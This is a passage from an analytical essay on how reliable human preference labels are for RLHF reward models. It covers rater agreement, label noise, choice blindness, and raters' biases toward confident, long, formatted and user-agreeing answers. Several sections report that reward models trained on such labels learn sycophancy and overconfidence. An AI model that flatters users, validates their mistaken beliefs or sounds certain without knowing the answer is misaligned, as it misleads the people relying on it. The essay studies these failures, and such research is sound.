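Agreement of 63% then gives p of about 0.755. A majority vote of five such raters is right about 90% of the time. So labels can be fairly good if they are pooled, even when the agreement rate sounds barely better than guessing. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.245. Two raters who each pick the wrong answer three-quarters of the time also agree 63% of the time, and the majority vote of five such raters is wrong about 90% of the time. Raters who share a bias, such as a liking for assertive answers, can even agree on the wrong answer for every pair.

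The calculation also assumes that both people are equally accurate, but Anthropic's 63% is the rate of agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may differ in accuracy. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time, and a majority of five crowdworkers would be right about 73% of the time, not 90%.

The other assumption is that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 26% of pairs are obvious and raters guess at random on the other 74%. They again agree 63% of the time, but now pooling their ratings doesn't help. However many raters vote, the majority is right on the obvious pairs and on half of the rest, which comes to 63%.

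Where enough raters had judged the same summaries, OpenAI found that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts a rise to about 78% if raters made independent errors on equally hard pairs. Agreement would not have risen if raters had all known the answer on some pairs and all guessed on the others. The summary labels therefore look a lot like noisy measurements of a standard that raters and researchers shared. We can't tell from this result whether that standard was accuracy or a taste in summaries.

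### The ceiling that unreliability sets

Psychologists use a more general formula, known as the attenuation formula, for how unreliable measurement weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the label × reliability of the standard)

If we know the right answers without error, their reliability is 1. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the correlation between single labels and the right answers can't exceed the square root of the labels' reliability.

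When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, the correlation between two raters is twice their agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 63% gives a correlation of 0.26, and the square root of that, 0.51, is the ceiling on a single rater's correlation with the truth. A rater who is right 75.5% of the time would have the same correlation with the truth. Averaging five raters raises the reliability to 5 × 0.26 / (1 + 4 × 0.26), or 0.64, and the ceiling to 0.80.

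The reliability of preference ratings limits how well they can measure helpfulness or correctness, but high reliability doesn't show that they measure either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot replies that placed advertisements in different ways. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the preferences in each half separately. The halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.966 or 0.975 depending on whether the ads were labeled. Individual raters can disagree a good deal and still produce an average this stable, but the average measures what people prefer, which may not be what serves them best.

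The same caution applies when developers replace human raters with language models. In TaP's check, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found a similar pattern when people and models each judged research articles twice. Its authors warn that a model may repeat the same bias on every run.

Bias can also come from working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change what raters reward. If each rater's good and bad days follow no particular pattern, the effect averages out like other noise. But averaging does not remove it if most raters spend months under strain that pushes their choices in the same direction, even when they never influence one another. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing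 it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and other safety work, not from comparing answers.

### Three readings of disagreement

When two raters choose differently, one of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. The Bradley-Terry formula models disagreement as this kind of error, and the remedy for such error is more raters.

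Raters may instead disagree because they want different things. For example, one reply to a question about a child's mild fever might give a temperature at which to call a doctor, while another mostly reassures. Two parents could have settled and reasonable preferences for different replies. Adding raters would show a developer which preference is more common, but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

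Two raters may also disagree because neither had a preference to report. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for help setting up a running routine. One reply is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The rater has to choose, and the choice goes into the dataset as a label. The sensible remedy is to leave the pair out or let the rater declare a tie.

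Some evidence suggests that raters disagree because they want different things. Wu cites *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) as showing that over 30% of examples had diverging preferences driven by systematic factors rather than random noise. If so, much of what reward models treat as noise is systematic disagreement. Those pairs may still have had a right answer. Raters who look up facts would disagree systematically with raters who reward a friendly tone, and on a factual question only the first group would be measuring correctness.

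Asking the same person again can help show why raters disagree. Someone with settled values should repeat her choice, while someone who slipped or had no preference often won't. Few preference datasets include such a retest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a small one, in which people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

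With only 29 pairs in the "slightly better" group, that rate could easily be several points higher or lower. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so 50% isn't quite the right baseline. Still, people who wrote the queries and were choosing for themselves changed their answers on about a quarter of the pairs where they had seen a big difference. If individuals change their answers this often, differing values can't explain all the disagreement between raters.

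Other judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, in reversed order, no one's rating moved by more than a point. Yet different people agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each rater seems to have applied their own standard consistently. Raters agreed more about similarity of form (0.606) than of meaning (0.329), which suggests that people agree more easily about things they can see at a glance. Rating similarity is a different task from choosing the better answer, so the result shows only that this pattern is possible.

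When OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion rarely resolves so many disagreements about values, so the simplest explanation is that one person had often noticed something the other had missed. But colleagues can also persuade each other when neither has missed anything, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

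### Scores with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues make the most sustained case that many raters have no preference to report. They start from older research on surveys and decisions. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind.

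Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, so it may change with the wording or the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the rating process, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed. The researchers would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the causes of artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

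In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chat models' answers out of 100, researchers found 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar items. In 136 of them, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer. In most of the others, a person had given different scores to different answers to the same prompt, which is what we want raters to do. So the 20% figure isn't the rate at which people contradicted themselves.

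Forty-four cases remained when the prompt, answer and model all had to match. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably find that answer either balanced or evasive.

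These proportions cover only cases where a rater was inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The sorting also depended on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so they classed every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude more or less by definition.

Someone asked whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden as part of a treasure-hunting hobby, and got an accurate explanation. The same person scored that explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another, so the two scores can't both have measured accuracy. However, scores out of 100 are less reliable than comparison labels. A person who scores generously on Monday and harshly on Friday may still choose the same answer on both days when she sees two side by side.

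The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, again out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 paired ratings, and report that 240 of these differed by at least 15 points. This count has a similar problem to the PRISM count, because the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful in four of the seven pairs, and about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected.

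The three pairs judged equivalent are a fairer test. On these, 70.8% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person scored a request to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. On the four pairs where one prompt should have seemed worse, 7.9% of the ratings went the wrong way by more than 15 points. Such errors are large, but most people didn't make them. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader might disagree. For example, the reactor prompt that got 0 is a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like ordinary engineering than its counterpart does.

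### The harm classifications that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they took the variance of each rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance they would expect from a random set of that rater's scores. The measure uses no repeated items, so it doesn't show whether raters would contradict themselves on a retest.

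Suppose one rater gives a harm score of 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, while another gives 90 to requests for methods and 10 to requests for help. The second rater is more careful, but her scores vary more within the theme, so she may well count as more inconsistent. Her average is also lower. This might explain why raters with high inconsistency gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness.

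The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would shift the overall average by only about half as much. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. The majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent ones. Seventeen flips would match the headline 18.6% only if there were about 91 prompts, so it isn't clear how that percentage relates to these counts. With panels this small, some verdicts near the cutoff will also flip by chance. The analysis shows that the choice of raters can change verdicts, but it doesn't establish that the discarded raters lacked real opinions.

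Ghafouri and colleagues are more careful about comparison labels than their headline suggests. They grant that labels probably capture clear differences in quality, and say that choosing between two concrete answers can be a more direct task than stating a view on an abstract question. They accept that training on a weak preference, such as choosing one answer in 75% of contexts, can be defensible, and they leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model. Their argument is strongest for contested values and trivial exchanges, which have little to do with whether a factual answer is right.

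### Raters who didn't notice a swap

Wu's experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* uses a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and experimenters then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened.

Wu had 50 participants each compare 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

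Wu takes this as evidence against the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But participants made their choices before the swap, and in ordinary RLHF the label would already be in the dataset by then. Someone who chose carefully could still miss the swap because she had forgotten the wording of two unfamiliar paragraphs, trusted the website, or wanted to finish the job. The page showed no second reply to compare with. We would expect missed swaps if the first choices had been arbitrary, but also if raters had good judgment and forgot what they had read.

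The reasons participants wrote give some support to the more charitable explanation. Language-model raters, with some manual checking, traced each reason to its likely source. In 34.5% of swapped trials, the reason fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen, even though she hadn't reported a swap. In 21% it fitted the substituted reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Many participants evidently remembered something of why they had made their original choice.

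The 21% are still a problem for anyone who relies on written justifications to check labels, as Nvidia's guideline did. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then showed her, as her choice, a muddled reply that called Lucifer a planet, and she praised it as "specific and accurate". People can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, so a plausible reason doesn't show that the rater used it.

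A better test of whether people's choices were arbitrary would be to show them the same pair again after a few days, with their earlier choices hidden. Wu leaves that for future work. His participants' 56.1% agreement with the original HH-RLHF labels may be more worrying. If the new and original raters were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right only about 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably arose because Anthropic's raters judged replies in their own conversations, while Wu's participants read other people's.

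### How many labels are wrong, and how much it matters

Wu tested how mislabeling affects reward models by training a small model (86 million parameters) and a larger one (2 billion) on HH-RLHF with a share of the labels deliberately flipped. The average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the small model and 33% for the larger one. Yet the small model's accuracy at predicting the original labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

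The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. A score gap of 1 means that raters choose the better answer 73% of the time. If someone flips 10% of labels at random, that rate falls to about 68% and the best-fitting gap to 0.78. With 30% flipped, the gap is 0.37. It reaches zero at 50% and reverses only above that. Below 50%, random errors shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores and make it harder to train on limited data, but they don't lead it to score worse answers higher.

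Wu reasonably warns that developers who watch only accuracy would miss the damage, because accuracy drops only slightly. The same numbers also show that the ranking of answers survives a lot of random noise. He then used the damaged models for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels flipped did no better than picking at random, although its own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. He judged the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures departure from those labels and would miss any mistakes already in them.

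It is harder to say how many labels were wrong to begin with. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged their scores. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the rater had rejected. A new model trained only on the pairs where the averages most favored the rejected answer did worse than chance on a separate test, and flipping those labels improved its performance. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 test pairs where the ten models' scores most favored the rater's choice, and on 16.4% of the 500 where they most favored the rejected answer.

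The 25% is close to the 24.5% error rate that the agreement formula gives for HH-RLHF. Wu puts the noise in the same data at 10–15%, but two raters who each had that error rate would agree about 75–82% of the time, well above the 63% agreement in HH-RLHF.

The two projects' results also conflict on whether the labels on close pairs matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on pairs with nearly equal scores did about as well as guessing, which suggests that those labels carry little information. Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Both findings seem unlikely to hold for the same dataset unless the projects had quite different sets of close pairs.

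The match between the two 25% estimates also shouldn't inspire much confidence, because neither involved checking whether an answer was correct. Ten reward models trained on the same labels learn the pattern that most of those labels follow, and the method treats a label as suspect when it breaks that pattern. Such a label is often a rater's mistake. But if most raters accept a fluent answer with an invented citation, and one rater looks the citation up and chooses the other answer, the method would flip her label.

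## Whether ratings follow confidence, length and format rather than accuracy

Researchers have compared the answers raters chose with those they rejected to find out what standard the raters share. They have repeatedly found that chosen answers tend to be more confident, longer, more neatly formatted and more likely to agree with the user. That alone doesn't show that raters made mistakes, because answers with these features may also be right more often.

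### Valid cues and biases

Suppose confident answers to a set of questions are correct 75% of the time and hesitant ones 60% of the time. A rater who knows nothing about the subject and always chooses the confident answer will pick the correct one in two-thirds of the pairs where exactly one answer is right. Confidence is a valid cue for her because she can see it and it correlates with accuracy, which she can't see.

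If confident and hesitant answers are each correct 60% of the time, a rater who picks the confident answer will be right only half the time when exactly one of the two is correct. Her preference for confidence is then just a bias, but her labels look the same as they would if confident answers were correct more often.

Two experiments help to show whether raters respond to style or accuracy. A style test varies only the style, for example by showing raters the same claims in confident and hesitant wording. If their choices shift, they are relying on style. An accuracy test varies only the accuracy, for example by changing one date in a paragraph. If their choices don't shift, they either haven't noticed the error or don't mind it.

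A style test can't establish a bias by itself. The rater in the example doesn't know that the experimenter has made the two versions equally accurate, so she would choose the confident one even if favoring confidence usually led her to the more accurate answer. To call her habit a bias, we also need to check the answers she ordinarily judges and see whether the confident ones are more accurate.

### What lowers a quality score

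Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did some of this checking. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions from four models, along with human-written versions. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text had any of ten errors:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
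- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring a required format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting information in the prompt, which they called inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A separate group of people scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. They saw two answers to the same prompt side by side, but gave each one a score instead of labelling which was better.

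Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the types of error in a response. The weight on each type is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered scores, but by much less. Four of the ten error types had a weight of zero, and these were the rarest.

Factual errors did lower the scores, which counts against the claim that ratings have nothing to do with truth. Their small weight is harder to interpret, because the crowdworkers recorded whether each error was present but not how serious it was. It can be reasonable to penalize refusals more, since a refusal usually leaves the user with nothing, while a wrong detail in a product description may barely matter.

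The marks for factual errors were also less reliable. Crowdworkers' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. That noise probably makes the regression understate how much a real factual error lowers a score compared with a refusal. We also can't tell from the regression whether the people giving scores cared little about errors or failed to notice them.

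Another problem probably pushed the weight up. Hosking and colleagues checked raters' attention by including some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these lower than the other answer over 97% of the time. But crowdworkers also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's general impression of an answer affects how they judge each error. If so, a mark for factual error partly reflects dislike, which we would expect to go with low scores.

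People who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to almost every type of error. Raters can evidently give errors more weight when something draws their attention to them, but a second experiment suggests that they often miss errors.

### Confident wording and missed errors

In that experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Two others were to use simple words, as if for a child, and to use the complex language of an expert. They also added a fifth model, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and dropped the human-written texts.

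An instruction about style might change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers for factual errors themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group marked an error. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers with no style instruction to 24% with the cautious one.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
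|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The crowdworkers marked far fewer errors than the researchers in every style, although they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Their pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers. The gap was widest for authoritative answers. The researchers marked errors about twice as often when the model was instructed to be authoritative as when it was instructed to be cautious, while the crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often.

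The researchers found more errors in the confident answers than in the less confident ones, so confidence was not a valid sign of accuracy here. This is better evidence of a bias than a correlation between confidence and ratings alone, because it includes a separate estimate of the answers' accuracy.

That estimate is rough, though. The 300 answers were split among five styles, about 60 each, so the researchers' error rates are based on roughly six wrong cautious answers and 14 wrong authoritative ones. A difference of that size could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues also expected from the start that assertiveness would mislead people, and they acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. The safer conclusion is that the authoritative answers were not noticeably more accurate, but crowdworkers treated them as if they were.

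The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of style. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which left fewer chances for error. Telling a model to sound authoritative also removes any link between how confident its answer sounds and how likely the answer is to be correct. Without that instruction, a model may hedge because it is more likely to be wrong, so the crowdworkers' trust in confident wording might have served them better on ordinary answers than on these.

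However, the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers than in simple ones, so raters would have had a slight reason to trust expert-sounding prose. This difference comes down to about four answers, so it too is weak evidence. The crowdworkers' own error rates hardly differed between simple and complex answers, which suggests they weren't using complexity to judge facts.

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity 0.53. But the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, and a good answer is more persuasive than a bad one, so the assertiveness rating partly measured quality already. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or better answers seemed more assertive.

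Answers written under an instruction to be authoritative got slightly higher quality scores than those written with no style instruction, and answers written under an instruction to be cautious got the lowest scores. People seem to have penalized hedging more than they rewarded authority.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines the same tendency from the user's side. In its tests, people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% if it began "I believe it's", and 96% if it began "I am certain it's". These figures measure trust, not which answer people judged better. Relying more on confident answers is sensible when a speaker is more likely to be right after saying "certain" than after saying "maybe". It becomes harmful when a model says "certain" whether or not it knows the answer.

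### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied comparison labels directly. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affects the rater's choice:

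P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Here φ₁ is 1 if answer A has more of the first feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α₁ is the weight on that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split by feature. If two answers differ on just one feature and its weight is 0.24, the formula predicts that raters will choose the answer with more of that feature 56% of the time.

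No single feature moved a response's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of the labels that Sharma and colleagues had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Raters' choices reflected several modest preferences combined, rather than close attention to any one feature.

Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features most predictive of raters' preferences, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. Both results are what we would expect if raters sometimes noticed errors and otherwise relied on their impression of the answer.

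A regression like this is a statistical substitute for both tests. The weight on agreement reflects raters' choices between answers that GPT-4 judged equally truthful, and the weight on truth reflects their choices between answers that match on the other 22 features. But the regression relies on GPT-4's judgment of truthfulness rather than a check against the facts. If a rater chose an answer because it was right and GPT-4 missed that, the regression may attribute the choice to another feature.

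In HH-RLHF, the rater and the user were the same person, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs also matched what the rater thought was true. A rater who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will choose an answer containing that claim, even if she is trying hard to pick the accurate one. She can make this mistake without liking flattery, so telling raters to reward honesty would not fix it.

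Sharma and colleagues also examined how people chose between convincing answers that endorsed a user's mistaken belief and answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the truthful answer, but they chose the sycophantic one in what the researchers called a non-negligible share of cases. The result shows that agreement and good writing can sometimes outweigh accuracy. Because the answers differed in both accuracy and agreement, it doesn't show how strongly people respond to either on its own.

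*From Preference Data to Personalization* offers a more discriminating test because it separates cases by whether the user was right. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments matched human ones on about 92% of 398 test items. The researchers then calculated the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was more validating minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

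The overall gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers most often validated the user equally. A rater who liked agreement for its own sake would show the same gap whether the user was right or wrong, so the breakdown by type of claim is more informative.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
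|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The two rows about moral and interpersonal claims give the fairest comparison because their subject matter is similar. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement mostly disappeared when the claim was invalid, and in Community Alignment it reversed. Those raters seem to have favored agreement mainly when the claim was valid. In Arena, the preference was slightly stronger when the user was wrong. Arena and HH-RLHF raters both judged replies to their own messages, so that can't by itself explain the difference between them.

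The published breakdown has no row for invalid factual claims, which would be the closest to a test of accuracy. Whether a moral claim is invalid is partly a matter of opinion, and in this case a language model made the judgment.

### Length and formatting

People often prefer longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites *A Long Way to Go* (2023) for the finding that length correlates with the labels in preference datasets. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Length could be a valid cue, because a longer answer can cover more of what the user needs. But it also has room for more false statements, and crowdworkers marked factual errors more often in long answers and, oddly, in short ones too.

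Sharma and colleagues listed features in advance, so they could only find preferences they had already thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead learn the features from the data. For each pair of answers, they convert both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks each difference into a few recurring components. It learns 32 components for each dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair.

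Movva and colleagues use a language model to describe a component in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that component is strong. They check the description with another model on 300 new pairs and discard it if the match is poor. They then use a regression to estimate how much an answer's chance of winning changes when it has the described feature, holding the difference in length constant.

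They applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some results for features related to format and confidence, in percentage points. The Reddit data consists of comments written by people, with upvotes used as labels.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
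| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |

In the Arena regression, formatting has a large effect even after controlling for length. Other datasets also favour structured answers. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its raters preferred paragraphs, so a reward model that learns to favour bullet points would be wrong about those raters.

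Raters' preference for confidence depended much more on the setting. PRISM encouraged people to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and raters marked down both definitive opinions and answers that declined to give any view. This is hard to explain if people generally prefer those who sound sure of themselves.

Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found models refusing sexual or otherwise toxic requests while the rival model complied. Voters were choosing the model that did what they had asked. This is a problem for safety, but it has little to do with accuracy.

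The HH-RLHF feature combines honest uncertainty with evasion. A second version of the analysis described the closest matching feature as deflecting the question by "expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". Early chat models did this a lot, often when a good answer was available, so a rater who marks it down may well be right. Movva and colleagues think the intended preference was probably for a helpful answer where one is possible, but they worry that a model could instead learn to avoid all uncertainty. They cite *Relying on the Unreliable* as finding that training on HH-RLHF does make models more overconfident.

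Before their analysis, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. They thought correctness might dominate the labels on these prompts, and doubted that embeddings would capture it. This was sensible for their purposes, but it means they measured the 19-point advantage for formatting on questions where accuracy matters least. We can't infer that voters would choose a neatly formatted wrong answer over a plain correct one. The effects are also correlations, as the researchers point out, so models that format well may be winning for other reasons.

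On Arena, Movva and colleagues' features recovered 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF they recovered only 30%. The researchers suggest that correctness specific to the prompt may be part of what the features miss. Much of what drove HH-RLHF's raters was evidently something other than the kind of style this method detects, but we can't assume it was accuracy.

### Adjusting Arena's leaderboard for style

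Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to visitors' votes, so a taste for formatting can raise a model's rank. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, addressed this in a 2024 post called *Does style matter?*, which set out to separate style from substance in the votes. The usual way to do this is to add a term to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γ·s)))

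Here s is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. The scores r_A and r_B then estimate how the models would compare if they wrote in the same style.

The adjustment removes the influence of style even when style is a valid cue. If the better models write longer answers because they know more, it takes away credit they deserved. It also adds no information about accuracy. An invented citation that impresses voters still counts in a model's favour, because the adjustment only corrects for style features such as length and bold text.

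Movva and colleagues show how much a leaderboard can depend on one kind of vote. They reversed the 1,000 Arena votes in which the feature for refusing unsafe requests was strongest, then recalculated the ratings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time. An adjustment for length and formatting would not have made this correction, which targeted the content of the answers.

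### Rewriting answers to isolate style

Of these studies, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to a proper test of style. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each exaggerated version back to normal, and they compared the two versions so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

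The reward models scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, and the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the change of sign seems more important, because it means that on average people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions that the reward models favoured.

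When the content stayed roughly the same, raters generally didn't prefer responses with jargon or padding, which counts against the view that they simply reward appearances. They chose the flattering version only about half the time, but they were judging replies to somebody else's opinions, and flattery is presumably less appealing when it is directed at someone else.

The reward models may have learned their biases from the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data shared by all four models. When only one answer in a pair used lists, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these human choices, but the data combines several datasets made in different ways, including one designed to correct biases in automated judges. The counts also don't control for quality,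 so the answers with lists may have been better in other respects.

The 65.5% preference for lists in the labels isn't comparable with the reward models' 89.5% preference. A reward model that has learned the 65.5% preference perfectly gives lists a bonus of about 0.64 points, so if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with lists always scores higher. A mild preference in the labels can therefore become a nearly unanimous ranking even when the reward model has learned it accurately. This doesn't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models' rankings often differed from the choices of the people judging the rewrites.

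Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. But disagreement rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery. Training a reward model to penalize a feature brings it closer to people's preferences only if people also dislike the feature.

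The rewrites didn't hold accuracy perfectly fixed either. In one published example, a short answer says that exercise reduces stress. The longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a stress hormone. A rater could reasonably like or dislike the longer answer because of these new factual claims. Making an answer vague also removes information, so vagueness isn't purely a matter of style.

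None of these studies included a test in which the style stays the same and only the accuracy of the answer changes. Such a test wouldn't be difficult to run. For example, a researcher could take a good recipe for sloe gin, the subject of one of Hosking and colleagues' prompts, and change one quantity so that it no longer works, leaving every other word alone. If raters chose the working recipe no more than half the time, the researcher could tell them that one quantity was wrong and ask them to find it. Better instructions or more time might improve the labels of raters who found it, because they had the knowledge to choose correctly and didn't use it. Asking the other raters to care more about accuracy wouldn't help, because they couldn't find the error even when told it was there.

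## Whether raters can recognise a correct answer when the task is hard

A rater who can't find the error in an answer has to rely on cues such as style, which may or may not favour the correct answer.

Suppose one answer in each pair is correct and the other contains an error. The rater has a 20% chance of noticing the error, and if she does, she chooses the correct answer. Otherwise she chooses the better-written answer, or guesses if they are equally well written. The table shows how often the correct answer wins with one rater and with a majority vote of five who notice errors independently.

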